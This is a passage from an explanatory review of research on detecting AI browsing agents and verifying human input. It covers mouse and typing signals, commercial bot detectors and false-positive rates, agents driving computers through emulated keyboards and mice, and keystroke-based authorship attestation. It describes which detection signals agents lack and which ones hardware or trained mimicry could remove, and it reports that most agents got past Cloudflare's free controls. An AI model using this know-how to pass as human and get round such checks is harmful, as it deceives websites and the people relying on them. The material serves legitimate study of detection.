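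That rules out the crudest shortcut, but the remaining features still depend on the task. Solving a visual CAPTCHA requires nearly constant mouse use, whereas someone reading an article may not touch the mouse for a minute, and someone tabbing through a form may hardly need it. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that future work should compare people and agents on the same tasks.

### People and agents on the same website

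*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared AI agents with people on a website built for the study, which had three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents completed about 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students completed 546 in total. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, ChatGPT's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern.

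All seven agents made the pointer jump to the target, then clicked. The students' pointers left a trail of intermediate positions, which was among the strongest signs of a person.

Typing varied much more from agent to agent. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text. Claude normally changed a field's contents directly, without any key events, but switched to individual keystrokes when the researchers asked it to type. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys one at a time, much faster than any person. Browser Use typed roughly 65 characters a second (about 15 milliseconds each), while someone typing 100 words a minute types about eight. The students typed with far more variable timing and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

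Deleting text turned out to be a weak sign of a person, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students pressed backspace or delete. Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed something equivalent, and Manus pressed delete before it started filling in a field. Pasting is also an unreliable sign of an agent, since people paste addresses and use password managers.

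Agents scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to a particular element, probably because they could read the page's underlying structure, and others moved down in short bursts, as if inspecting one screenful at a time. The students generally scrolled further and for longer, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures, so a rule that long scrolls mean a person would have misclassified it as human.

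Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell all eight groups apart, the seven agents and the students. They report its performance as an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of sessions given a label that deserve it, with recall *R*, the share of sessions deserving the label that receive it:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score reaches 1 only when both are perfect. With behavioural features alone, the average over the eight groups was 0.9994. But when the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. A shop can't collect training sessions for every page layout and every reason to visit, so the lower figures are probably closer to what it would get from a ready-made detector. Confusing Comet with Atlas also lowers the score, so these figures don't show how often the classifier mistook an agent for a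 person.

Adding details of the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts, raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. The experiment's design may have inflated this improvement. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' three machines or in the cloud, and no student's browser details matched an agent's. Such matches would often occur on a real website, for example when a customer installs an agent in her own browser. Most of these details then stay the same whether she or the agent is shopping.

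Detection also takes time. The behavioural score kept improving for about three minutes, and most agents finished a whole task within that time. With the browser details included, the score levelled off after about one minute. A shop that has to decide before releasing tickets may have less evidence than the headline result used.

The same researchers also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

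### How an agent solves a task

Pointer jumps and impossibly fast typing come from the software that carries out an agent's decisions. The decisions themselves might also differ from a person's. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences by comparing 97 people with 150 agent runs on 30 short tasks, mostly taken from psychology experiments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each used for 50 of the runs.

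In one task, the player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards, some riskier than others. The output is the amount won. The process includes how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss, and how much they explore early on. Two players can win the same amount after making quite different choices.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between people's and agents' results. They then trained a random forest for each task and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

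| Information given to the classifier | 13 tasks with similar results | 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Process | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Two of the tasks were picture CAPTCHAs. People and agents solved them about equally well but clicked the squares in different orders, so a website that checked only the answer would have missed the difference.

Much of this evidence doesn't depend on browser automation, because the choice of a card is the same whether it is made with a mouse or by a program. In that respect, the findings of Rmus and colleagues may outlast those from Munich, which depend on how the click is produced.

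An AUC of 0.88 is too low for a single task to decide who may enter, because the classifier would rank a person and an agent in the wrong order about one time in eight. Combining several tasks should help, but each takes up to a minute, and few customers would complete ten to buy a ticket. Ordinary shopping provides less evidence, because researchers don't have decades of experiments on choices such as which concert seats people pick.

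Agents can also learn to choose as people do. On text versions of three of the tasks, a classifier labelled at most 20% of the three commercial models' sessions as human. It labelled 44% as human for Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million human decisions. For models that the researchers trained to match the measured features, the average was 66% and the highest was 90.5%. That average fell to 20% on a task the models had not been trained on.

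Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically to stay ahead. Websites would then have to keep replacing their tasks, as they do with puzzle CAPTCHAs. Three of the paper's four authors work at a company called Proof of Human, and two of them founded Roundtable, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of detection. The fourth is at Princeton University.

### Comparing commercial detectors

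A detection rate means little without the rate at which people are mistaken for agents. Choudhary and colleagues found that a model based on one feature caught every agent at every level of disguise, but only because it labelled every session "agent". Agents made up a third of the data, so its precision was 0.33.

Published comparisons of commercial products tend to leave out that error rate. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five products, including the company's own. Each product faced 150 automated sessions, in which three kinds of bot attempted each of five web tasks ten times. Roundtable's product, also called Proof of Human, had the highest detection rate, at more than 86%. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha followed, and FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare Turnstile came last. The lowest rate was 33%.

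Only 50 of the 150 sessions came from what Roundtable classed as AI agents. The others came from simple scripts and from tools that take over a real browser, some of which also use AI. The overall detection rates therefore don't show how well a product detects agents. A product could reach 33% by catching all 50 scripted sessions and nothing else. A product that caught 130 of the 150 sessions could have missed 20 from agents, and so detected only 60% of them.

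Roundtable concedes that it did not test how often each product flags people, that outsiders can't reproduce the results, and that it used bots in their default configurations. The hCaptcha figure is an upper bound because Roundtable counted a session as detected if hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it, even if the agent declined to try, as many did. Roundtable says its own product did best because it uses behaviour as well as device details. The FP-Agent results make that plausible, but Roundtable is not neutral, since it designed the test, chose the bots and sells the winning product.

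Disguised agents may be much harder to catch. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which six detection tools missed most of the agents. Resemble AI ran the test, and its own detector flagged at least 98.8% of the same agents. Rijo notes that neither result comes with a sample size or the rate at which people were wrongly flagged.

### Why an accurate detector still flags many people

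Even a detector that rarely misses agents and rarely flags people can be wrong about a large share of the sessions it flags. Suppose a shop has 100,000 sessions, 2% of them by agents, and its detector flags 99% of agent sessions and 1% of human sessions. It would flag 1,980 agent sessions and 980 human sessions, so about a third of the flagged sessions would be human.

- Of the 2,000 agent sessions, it flags 1,980.
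- Of the 98,000 human sessions, it flags 980.

Of the shop's 2,960 flagged sessions, 980, or 33%, came from people. The detector correctly classifies 99% of people and 99% of agents, but there are 49 times as many people, so a 1% error rate wrongly flags many of them.

In general, if agents make up a share *b* of sessions, and the detector flags a share *d* of agents and a share *f* of people, then the proportion of flagged sessions that are human is

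*f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*).

With *d* at 99% and *f* at 1%, the result depends heavily on *b*:

| Agents among 100,000 sessions | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 19,800 | 800 | 4% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,980 | 980 | 33% |
| 200 (0.2%) | 198 | 998 | 83% |

The share of traffic that comes from agents varies by website and is hard to know, since an undetected agent counts as a person. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by the security company Human Security, which found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew very quickly in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of all traffic. Most AI-driven traffic went to shopping, media and travel sites, so a ticket shop might see more agents than average. The share has probably risen since, which would make a flagged visitor more likely to be an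 agent even if the detectors did not improve.

The effect also applies to precision figures in the research. In the Munich data, where agents ran a third of the sessions, one detector with only two features had a precision of 99.4%. That means it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the other sessions. If it wrongly flagged the shop's customers at the same rate and agents ran 2% of sessions, its precision would fall to about 87%.

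Roundtable claims on its product page, *Invisible, continuous verification*, that its product detects 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of people, based on its own benchmark. If those rates held at a shop where agents made up 2% of sessions, about 9% of flagged sessions would be human. If agents made up 0.2% of sessions, about half would be. The error rate for people is therefore at least as important to a shop as the detection rate, and the shop would benefit from measuring it on its own customers.

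The effect on the 980 people depends on how the shop responds. If it cancels their orders, it loses sales and angers customers. If it shows them a puzzle, most will be annoyed but get through, and so will some of the 1,980 agents. It could also delay only the largest orders for a manual check, which limits the harm but won't stop an agent that buys two tickets.

The errors are also unlikely to fall on customers at random. Someone who dictates her address, pastes her card number and moves between fields with the keyboard produces little pointer movement and no typing rhythm. A customer with unusual habits like these may fail both a first and a second check, and fail again on her next visit. If errors were random, the second check would wrongly flag only one in a hundred of the people who failed the first. The people in these studies were students, paid participants and CAPTCHA solvers, and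 none of the papers reports separate results for users of assistive technology.

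## What changes when the agent uses a real keyboard, mouse or screen?

Most agents in the detection studies acted through browser software, and the clearest signs of an agent were pointer jumps and missing scroll events. An agent can bypass that software by using a device that the computer treats as an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

### HIDAgent

*HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a device of this kind, built at Carnegie Mellon University for research on how people might use agents. It connects the computer running the agent to a target, which can be a laptop or a phone. The agent sees the target's screen through its video output and chooses an action. The device then sends the target the keyboard and mouse reports for that action. These arrive the same way as reports from an ordinary keyboard and mouse, so the operating system and browser handle them as usual. The target needs no extra software.

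Bigham gives several reasons for keeping an agent outside the machine it operates. Someone may not trust the machine, or may want to use her own agent, which remembers her earlier tasks, with someone else's computer. Researchers could study agents on volunteers' phones without installing anything. One agent could also work across several devices. In one demonstration, Bigham asked an agent on a laptop to find out how to turn on an iPhone's high-contrast mode, then moved the device to the phone so the agent could change the setting.

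Another prototype is for blind people who use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. Their preferred screen reader may not be available on a public kiosk or a friend's phone, so the prototype turns the picture of the target's screen into a web page that their own screen reader can read, and it passes their clicks and typing back to the target. The user chooses every action, but the target receives it from a device that imitates a keyboard, so a website that managed to block all such devices would block the user too.

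Bigham informally tested two agents, one using Claude and the other using locally run models, on Android, iOS, macOS and Windows. The tasks were simple, such as creating a note with a given title. Both agents completed some of the steps, and the one using Claude did substantially better, but he reports no success rates. The agents had trouble finding the right app on Android and often misjudged where things were on large desktop screens. One mistake was trying to open Firefox on an iPhone. These failures came from the models' decisions, not from the device, and models have improved since, so current agents would probably fail less often.

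The target devices also reacted to the new hardware. iPhones needed the most preparation before they accepted a mouse and keyboard. Android displayed a request for permission to share the screen. Macs and Windows PCs displayed keyboard set-up windows, which Bigham could dismiss or ignore. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that Macs require explicit permission before a new input device can be used. Both accounts may be true if Macs differ by model or settings. In either case, the prompt appears to whoever is at the machine, and an owner who has just plugged in her agent will agree to it.

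Bigham worries most about machines that people can physically reach but don't fully control. For example, a school may lock down its laptops to prevent automation but let pupils connect a keyboard and mouse, so a pupil could use an AI agent against the school's rules. HIDAgent doesn't defeat passwords, so an agent using it would still have to enter one. But in this case the person with access to the port wants the agent to work, a situation that Not-a-Bot leaves out.

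### What does a computer learn about a new keyboard?

*SoK*, a 2018 review of USB security by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, describes what happens when someone plugs in a USB device. The computer requests the maker's name, the vendor and product numbers and a serial number from the device. It then gives the device an address, requests a list of its functions, and loads a driver for each one. A single device can have several functions. A headset, for example, may include a keyboard function for its volume buttons, so a second "keyboard" on a computer isn't suspicious in itself.

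The *Device Class Definition for Human Interface Devices (HID)* includes a full example of the information a keyboard gives a computer about itself, using an imaginary keyboard made by "ACME" with the serial number "ABC123". One field is for the language printed on the keys, but most devices leave it at zero. A device may also include a table of which part of the human body operates each control. The table describes how the designers expected people to use the device, so it stays the same if a machine presses the buttons.

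None of these answers proves a device's origin. USB devices "self-report their identity and capabilities without authentication" (*Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch*, 2015). A serial number is just text that the device sends to any computer that requests it. Tian and colleagues note that an attacker can reprogram the vendor and product numbers to get around a computer's list of permitted or banned devices. An emulated keyboard can therefore give the same answers as a well-known brand's keyboard.

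The Cinch paper adds that operating systems often activate a new device without asking the user. These systems can't tell which device she meant to connect, or whether she connected the new one herself.

For years USB-IF didn't regard corrupted USB devices as its problem. In a 2014 statement quoted by Tian and colleagues, it argued that corrupting a device would require physical access to it. A person who lets an agent use their own USB keyboard or mouse has that access.

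The ticket shop gets less information than the computer, because browser events include none of these details. A school or employer can install software that lists the devices attached to its laptops and records when each one appeared. That software might detect a new keyboard, even if it couldn't confirm who made it.

### What would a certified keyboard add?

USB has a way for devices to prove their origin. USB-IF (2019) launched an authentication programme that lets a computer check a USB-C device or charger cryptographically before relying on it, to protect against poor chargers and malicious hardware or firmware. Authentication was optional at launch and still is. The logo rules in USB-IF (2026) require a product to pass the authentication test only "if USB Authentication is supported", so a maker can sell an ordinary keyboard that offers no proof of its origin.

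Tian and colleagues checked the method's specification with formal verification, which uses mathematics to search for ways a protocol can fail. They found several attacks and concluded that design flaws prevent the method from meeting its security goals.

Suppose a better scheme in which every keyboard of some model had its own attestation key and signed each keystroke report together with the shop's challenge. A home-made device could no longer pass as that model, and the shop would know that nothing had altered the reports after they left the keyboard. If the shop refused all other keyboards, it would keep out HIDAgent in its present form. Because each keyboard would have a different attestation key, the shop could also limit the number of orders per keyboard, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

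The shop would need help from the makers of operating systems and browsers, because today's browser events have no field for a signature. It would also have to check the keyboard's firmware, not just its model, because a certificate that covered only the hardware would still be valid for a keyboard that typed by itself. Many genuine keyboards let their owners store macros, so that one press sends a whole sentence, and owners of keyboards that run QMK can change the firmware itself.

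Even if the keyboard ran approved firmware, its signature would be no better evidence of a person than the signing mouse's, because a machine can press the keys. The check would reject the blind customer using Bigham's prototype but accept an agent with a mechanical finger and an approved keyboard.

*USBCaptchaIn* (2018), a design for industrial control systems, tests for a person when a keyboard is first connected. A small device between the keyboard and the computer displays a random five-character code, and blocks the keyboard's input until someone types the code on it. This stops a malicious device that types a fixed script, because the attacker couldn't have known the code when writing the script. An agent can type the code if it can see it, and otherwise its owner can help. Once the code is accepted, all later keystrokes go straight to the computer.

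### Which signals disappear, and which may remain?

The Munich study's perfect detection score doesn't apply to agents that use hardware. Choudhary and colleagues excluded hardware input from their threat model and write that agents using hardware mouse emulators "would likely evade our detector". They didn't test this prediction, but it follows from their finding that the detector recognised browser automation.

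| Signal | Agent using browser automation | Agent using an external keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| A flag that the browser sets when automation software controls it | Often present, though easy to hide | Absent |
| Pointer jumps and missing scroll events | Common | Depends on what the device sends |
| Rhythm of typing and clicking | Often too fast or too regular | May remain |
| Choices and mistakes during the task | May differ from a person's | The same as with browser automation |
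| Movement of a phone when someone touches it | Missing | Missing, unless something touches the phone |
| History of the account and network | Depends on who runs the agent | The same as with browser automation |

Only the browser's flag is certain to disappear. A device can send the dense stream of small movements that a hand produces, but it doesn't have to. HIDAgent would probably be fairly easy to recognise. Bigham's software moves the pointer in many small steps of equal size for accuracy, which leaves a very regular trail. It also pauses briefly between commands because the targets couldn't keep up otherwise. He lists moving, clicking and typing among its basic functions, but not turning a scroll wheel. He wasn't trying to disguise the agent, and someone who was could presumably make it harder to recognise.

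#### Timing

The best evidence on whether typing rhythm would still reveal a machine comes from research on malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type harmful commands within seconds of being plugged in. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) examines whether a detector can recognise such typing from timing alone, without knowing the user or reading the text.

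The study used 18,816 recorded sessions of people typing. Twelve programs, ranging from simple random delays to neural networks trained on human typing, generated artificial versions of each session with the same text but different timing. The detector's only inputs were how long each key stayed down and the gap before the next key.

A random forest trained on a mixture of these programs had an AUC above 0.9 against nine of the 12. Against the two hardest, its AUC was about 0.71, so it would rank a human session and an artificial one in the wrong order nearly three times in ten. Neither of those two was among the most sophisticated of the 12. Sophistication mattered less than whether the detector had trained on timing produced in a similar way. Detectors trained on a single program often did badly on programs of a different kind. Similarly, the Munich detectors trained without agents missed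 many agents.

Accuracy rose quickly up to about 70 keystrokes and then mostly levelled off. A customer who types her name, email address and postal address will easily exceed 70 keystrokes, but if her browser fills in the form, she may type almost nothing and the shop would have little to judge.

Lotto and colleagues didn't send any of the artificial typing through a real USB device, which would have changed its timing. If the computer collects reports every ten milliseconds, a key held for 93 milliseconds will appear to have been down for 90 or 100. The device's firmware and the operating system add further delays. Lotto and colleagues say these effects could hide signs of a machine or create new ones. They also didn't measure how often a working detector would mistake people for machines, and their recordings don't cover every kind of keyboard or accessibility tool.

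An agent's pauses between actions might also help. The Munich detector didn't need them, but Choudhary and colleagues suggest that features they found redundant may become necessary when agents use other kinds of input. HIDAgent would still pause, since its model has to process a picture of the screen before each action. But people pause too, for instance to compare seats or find a bank card.

#### Choices and mistakes

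The differences in choices that Rmus and colleagues found should mostly remain when an agent uses an external mouse. But the agents they tested didn't use one, and an agent that sees only a picture of the screen may make different mistakes from one that can also read the page's structure.

The shop may also miss some of an agent's strangest behaviour, because the shop's script starts recording only when its page loads. For example, the script would not record an agent opening three wrong apps before it finds the browser.

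#### Physical motion

When a finger taps a phone, the phone moves slightly, and its motion sensors register the movement. An external keyboard and mouse can operate the phone while it lies still on a desk, but they can't alter its sensor readings, so an app that compares taps with motion could notice the difference. However, *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software with deep control of a phone's operating system could produce matching touch and motion data that detectors usually accepted as human.

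A still phone isn't good evidence of an agent, because people put phones on stands and use them with ordinary keyboards, and some disabled people operate them through switches. Desktop computers usually have no motion sensor for a website to check.

#### Account and network history

A shop can also look at what an account has done before, how many accounts share a network address or payment card, and how quickly orders arrive. The input device doesn't affect any of these. Fifty new accounts that order from one network address within a minute look suspicious whether agents place the orders through browser automation or fifty external keyboards.

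This evidence works best against bulk buying. A customer who connects an agent to her own laptop gives it her account, home network and payment card, all of which have a real person's history. If the agent buys two tickets, the order fits that history.

### Evidence from remote work and games

People have already used external hardware to operate other people's computers on a large scale. The US Justice Department described a scheme in which workers abroad, linked to North Korea, held remote jobs at American companies. At least five helpers in the United States together kept hundreds of the companies' laptops in their homes and gave the workers access to them, sometimes by connecting the laptops to keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) switches. These devices send the screen's picture to a distant operator and bring the operator's typing and mouse movements back. In an earlier announcement, the department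 put the companies' losses at $3 million or more.

This is nearly the same arrangement as HIDAgent, with a person in place of the model. It shows that someone can do paid work through such hardware while the employer believes an employee in the United States is at the keyboard. The network evidence was also misleading, because the laptops were in American homes.

The case doesn't show that an AI agent would go unnoticed, because the workers were people, with human typing and judgement, although the long connection may have affected their timing. A test for a living person at the controls could have correctly returned "human" and still missed the fraud, because the companies needed to know which person was working and where. The case also can't be used to estimate how often such schemes are detected, since prosecutions involve only the schemes that somebody discovered.

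Some players of online console games also disguise their input hardware. They connect a mouse through an adapter that presents it to the console as a gamepad, because a mouse usually aims faster and more precisely than a thumbstick. A game can look for this mismatch by checking for aiming that a thumbstick could hardly produce. An agent's device identifies itself as a mouse and sends mouse movements, so there is no such mismatch to find.

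The player with the adapter also still chooses where to aim. Some adapters run scripts, for example to steady a weapon as it fires. That is closer to automation, but a script that repeats one correction is much easier to describe in advance than an agent that reads an unfamiliar page and decides what to click. Success against game adapters would therefore be weak evidence of success against agents on a shopping site.

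### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested an AI agent using external hardware against the human-presence tests that websites use. Bigham reports no such test. Choudhary and colleagues name other input methods as a priority for their next work, and Lotto and colleagues call for trials with physical devices. Claims that hardware makes agents undetectable, or that current products can detect them, therefore lack direct evidence.

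A useful experiment would keep the website, tasks and AI model the same and change only how the input arrives. If a product detected the agent when it used browser automation but not when it used an external keyboard and mouse, the product was detecting the automation. If it detected the agent in both cases, it might be responding to the agent's timing or choices, or to the external device itself.

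To separate these explanations, the experiment would also need to test people. Some would use an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and others would send their actions through the same external device as the agent, as users of Bigham's accessibility prototype do. If a product flagged the people using the device as often as it flagged the agent, it would be detecting the device. It could then block agents only by also blocking people who depend on such hardware.

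## Does proof of human typing show that a person wrote the words?

Proof of human typing doesn't show that a person wrote the words, because a person can type text that an AI produced. A student might ask a chatbot for an essay, read it from a phone and type it into an exam website. Checks on the keyboard, the touch and the typist could all correctly pass her, even though she didn't write the essay.

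Schools, publishers and courts often need to know who wrote a text, unlike a ticket shop, which has little reason to care who composed an order. Several inventors have proposed using a record of the typing as evidence of authorship.

### What signing keyboards sign

*Humanity's Last Keyboard*, a page on the hardware crowdfunding site Crowd Supply, describes a demonstration keyboard with a security chip in every key. Each time a key is pressed, its chip signs a record of which key it was and when it went down and came up. At the end, the typist presses a thumb on a fingerprint sensor in the space bar, and the keyboard seals the words, the typing rhythm and the typist's identity into one proof. The proof fits into a web link, so a reader can check it in a browser without contacting the maker.

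If the chips work as described, nobody can change a letter or its recorded time afterwards. But each signature shows only that a key was pressed, and a machine can press keys. The thumbprint shows that an enrolled finger touched the space bar at the end, not who typed the text. Even if the same person typed everything, they may have copied the words from a phone beside the keyboard.

A browser can check the proof's signatures on its own, but the reader still has to know that the signing keys belong to a real keyboard. Any maker can use the protocol. Crowd Supply presents the proof as requiring no trust, but its description doesn't mention a certificate that would confirm where the keys come from.

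An adapter between an ordinary keyboard and the computer can give the keyboard a similar ability. In one hobbyist's prototype, the typist presses one key to start a message and another to end it, and the adapter adds a signature after the text. Data can travel from the signing chip to the computer but not back, so malware on the computer can't submit its own text for signing. The signature covers the text, but not who typed it, the typing rhythm or the date. It is evidence that the characters came from whatever device was plugged into the keyboard socket.

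Both devices are demonstrations. Like the keystroke proofs that Jamshed and colleagues designed for email, they link a text to key presses but don't show who composed it.

### Does timing reveal who composed the text?

Typing rhythm might show that the person typing also wrote the words, since people stop to think when they compose. David Condrey argued in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026) that detectors can't rely on this. He is also the sole author of *Witnessd* and of several other papers on typing as evidence. His company, Writerslogic, builds software that records how a document is written, so he has an interest in showing that simple detectors fail and that fuller records work.

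His argument uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of a class copied their essays, a teacher who knows nothing else about an essay has one bit of uncertainty about whether it was copied, as with a coin toss. A typing record that settled the question would supply one bit of information. If the odds were still even after she studied the record, it would supply none.

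Let *T* be the timing of the keystrokes, *C* whether the typist composed or copied, *s* the text, and *u* the way this typist's hands move. Condrey makes three assumptions:

1. The detector observes only the timing.
2. For a given text and typist, the hands move alike in both cases, so that P(*T* | *s*, *u*, composed) = P(*T* | *s*, *u*, copied).
3. The copyist types the same characters that a composer would have typed.

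It follows that

*I*(*T*; *C* | *s*, *u*) = 0,

where the bar means "given". The mutual information between timing and authorship is zero. A cleverer detector doesn't help, because a score calculated from *T* can't contain more information about *C* than *T* does.

The proof is very short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the second assumption. If timing is the same in both cases, it can't distinguish them. Condrey calls this assumption idealised and cites evidence that it is false, but argues that the real difference is too small to use.

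He supports this with a formula. Suppose that some measurement follows a bell curve for composing and another of the same width for copying, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. If half the sessions are copied, the best possible cut-off still misclassifies a share

Φ(−*d*/2)

of them, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Condrey's measurement is how much the gaps between keystrokes vary. He gives *d* as 1.28 when people copy fixed phrases, which means an error rate of 26%. For essays he gives 0.14, which means 47%, hardly better than guessing.

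These figures show the limits of only one timing measurement. A detector could also consider how long the pauses are and where they fall, but Condrey treats 26% as the minimum error for any classifier.

The paper also reports that detectors with perfect scores on plain automated typing accepted at least 99.8% of artificial samples designed to resemble human typing. Condrey separately examined people copying AI text by hand, in 34 sessions in which, by his account, students typed out AI-generated essays. All 34 passed a cut-off that had perfectly separated people from plain automated typing, as expected, because the cut-off detects whether a person did the typing.

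### Do people type differently when they copy?

The 34 sessions came from *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). Forty students answered questions in one session without help and in another with internet access and tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers added two older collections in which people had both written freely and retyped a text, then trained a neural network to tell unaided writing from the rest.

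| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training and test samples from the same collection | 81–86% |
| People the network had not been trained on | 64–67% |
| A collection the network had not been trained on | 52–73% |

The network did better than guessing, which would score about 50%, but not well enough for a school to safely act on its results. With unfamiliar people, it labelled about 40% of honest writing as assisted. The paper's error rates for that test imply that accuracy was closer to 60% than the table shows.

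The result doesn't isolate timing either. The network also received the code of each key, including backspace, so its input included some of the editing. Every student did the assisted session second, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

Condrey's account of this study is unreliable. Kundu and colleagues studied people who typed, and assumed that the exam software would block pasting, but Condrey writes that they compared human typing with text inserted without typing. He also credits them with the figure of 1.28, which isn't in their paper.

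Other evidence is hard to assess. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) refers to "reliable detection" of copied writing from keystroke patterns, but cites a paper that was still in preparation. Condrey gives two incompatible accounts of a 2025 study by Mehta and colleagues. In January he described it as another test against inserted text, but in March he said it tested detectors against people copying AI text and that they achieved an F1 score above 97%. If the March account is correct, copying may be much easier to detect than his January paper suggests.

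#### Where the pauses fall

*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, March 2026) makes a more hopeful case. Someone composing has to think of a difficult phrase before typing it, while someone copying only has to read it. Condrey therefore estimates the complexity of each part of a text and calculates how it correlates with the length of the pause before that part. A correlation of 1 would mean that harder parts always follow longer pauses, and 0 would mean no such tendency. Condrey gives correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying.

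The two ranges come from different people doing different tasks. Those who composed text wrote essays or academic papers, while most of the copying data come from a typing test with short phrases. Condrey acknowledges that a study should record the same people composing and copying. He puts the difference at *d* = 1.82, which would still mean an error rate of 18% by the formula in his January paper.

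The March paper's main result is an AUC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers. The detector had to distinguish these essays from pasted text and three kinds of artificial timing, but not from text that a person had copied by hand, so we can infer little from this result about the student with the phone.

*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) cites a finding from 300 of the essay writers as evidence against retyping. Their typing had an autocorrelation of 0.111, meaning a long gap was slightly more likely than usual to follow another long gap. In a simulated replay with the gaps in random order, the figure was about zero. This shows that the gaps in human typing aren't randomly ordered, but a copyist's typing may have the same pattern.

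#### What people change

A full editing record includes the changes to the text as well as their timing, so the zero-information result doesn't apply to it. A writer may delete half a sentence, rephrase it and go back to add a word earlier on, while a copyist mostly types straight through and corrects typing errors.

Condrey reports a revision ratio of 0.23 for genuine writing and 0.02 for copying. This is the most relevant comparison in his papers, but its origin is unclear. He takes both figures from ScholaWrite, which he describes as a collection of academic writing, and doesn't say who did the copying. He gives the collection's size as 143 people in one paper and ten in another.

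Revisions can also come from a chatbot. Someone who types out a chatbot's paragraph, asks for a better version and then changes the text to match will leave a record full of real edits, though she may not be trying to hide anything. Someone who did want to deceive could rehearse typing a text with suitable pauses. Condrey estimates that this would take 30 to 60 minutes of preparation for 1,500 words, about as long as writing them, but he didn't test the estimate on anyone.

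People who write with AI may also type with an ordinary rhythm. In his January paper, Condrey examined 1,446 sessions in which people could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The gaps between keystrokes varied slightly more among those who accepted at least half of the suggestions than among those who accepted fewer.

### How process attestation works

Process attestation extends remote attestation from the state of a device to the way a document developed over time. Condrey (2026), in *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification*, puts the recording program in a trusted execution environment because the writer, who controls the computer, may be the person trying to cheat. A session runs like this:

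1. The verifier sends a fresh number, and the recorder uses it to start a deliberately slow calculation. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more processors doesn't speed it up.
2. The writing program passes keystrokes to the recorder, which measures their timing.
3. Every 30 seconds, the recorder creates a checkpoint. It combines the typing measurements, a hash of the document's content and the latest result of the slow calculation.
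4. The recorder links the checkpoint to the previous one with another hash, and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, the links and a sample of the calculation.

A four-hour session produces 480 checkpoints. A student who pastes in a finished essay at the last minute can't produce a valid four-hour record in a few seconds. She also can't insert an earlier draft without redoing every later checkpoint. A valid record is therefore useful evidence that a document grew over time. But the calculation takes just as long if she spends those four hours copying, or if an agent does the typing.

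The recorder also depends on where its keystrokes come from, and Condrey describes three levels of protection. At the lowest, software passes the keystrokes along, and he concedes that the recorder can't tell genuine keystrokes from fabricated ones. At the next, the operating system's core supplies them, so faking them means breaking into that core. At the highest, they arrive over a trusted path from a physical device, but a machine can still operate that device.

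A detailed typing record can reveal a person's mood or early signs of illness. Condrey's privacy paper therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the verifier whether the measurements at each checkpoint fall within a normal human range without revealing the measurements. The proof does not make that range fair. Condrey notes that people with motor or visual impairments, older adults and people who write in other scripts may fall at its edges. People who dictate produce no keystrokes to measure.

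### What Condrey claims and what he tested

In the privacy paper, Condrey claims that even a hardware device that injects keystrokes can't get around the design, because the keystrokes would have to keep pace with the slow calculation and match the difficulty of the text, which a replay device can't observe. This argument is reasonable for a device that plays back a fixed recording, but an AI agent types in real time and has access to the text because it is composing it. Condrey reports no test of keystroke injection by either a replay device or an AI agent.

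*Witnessd* reports 31,000 trials, in which the software accepted all 1,000 valid records and rejected all 30,000 forgeries. The trials show that the cryptography worked against people who lacked the secret key. They don't show that the typist wrote the text, and the paper doesn't claim they do: "A human who types AI output produces valid evidence."

Condrey measured the speed and crash recovery of the trusted-hardware recorder on one Intel server processor. The protection made each checkpoint take 24% longer, and the recorder took an average of 148 milliseconds to restart after a crash. He simulated how often the recorder would be available, but did not test whether it could recognise fabricated typing. In the same paper, he reports an AUC of 0.78 for what appears to be the same comparison that produced 0.83 in March. He notes that one of the measurements was zero in every forged session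 "by construction", and that the AUC without it was 0.76.

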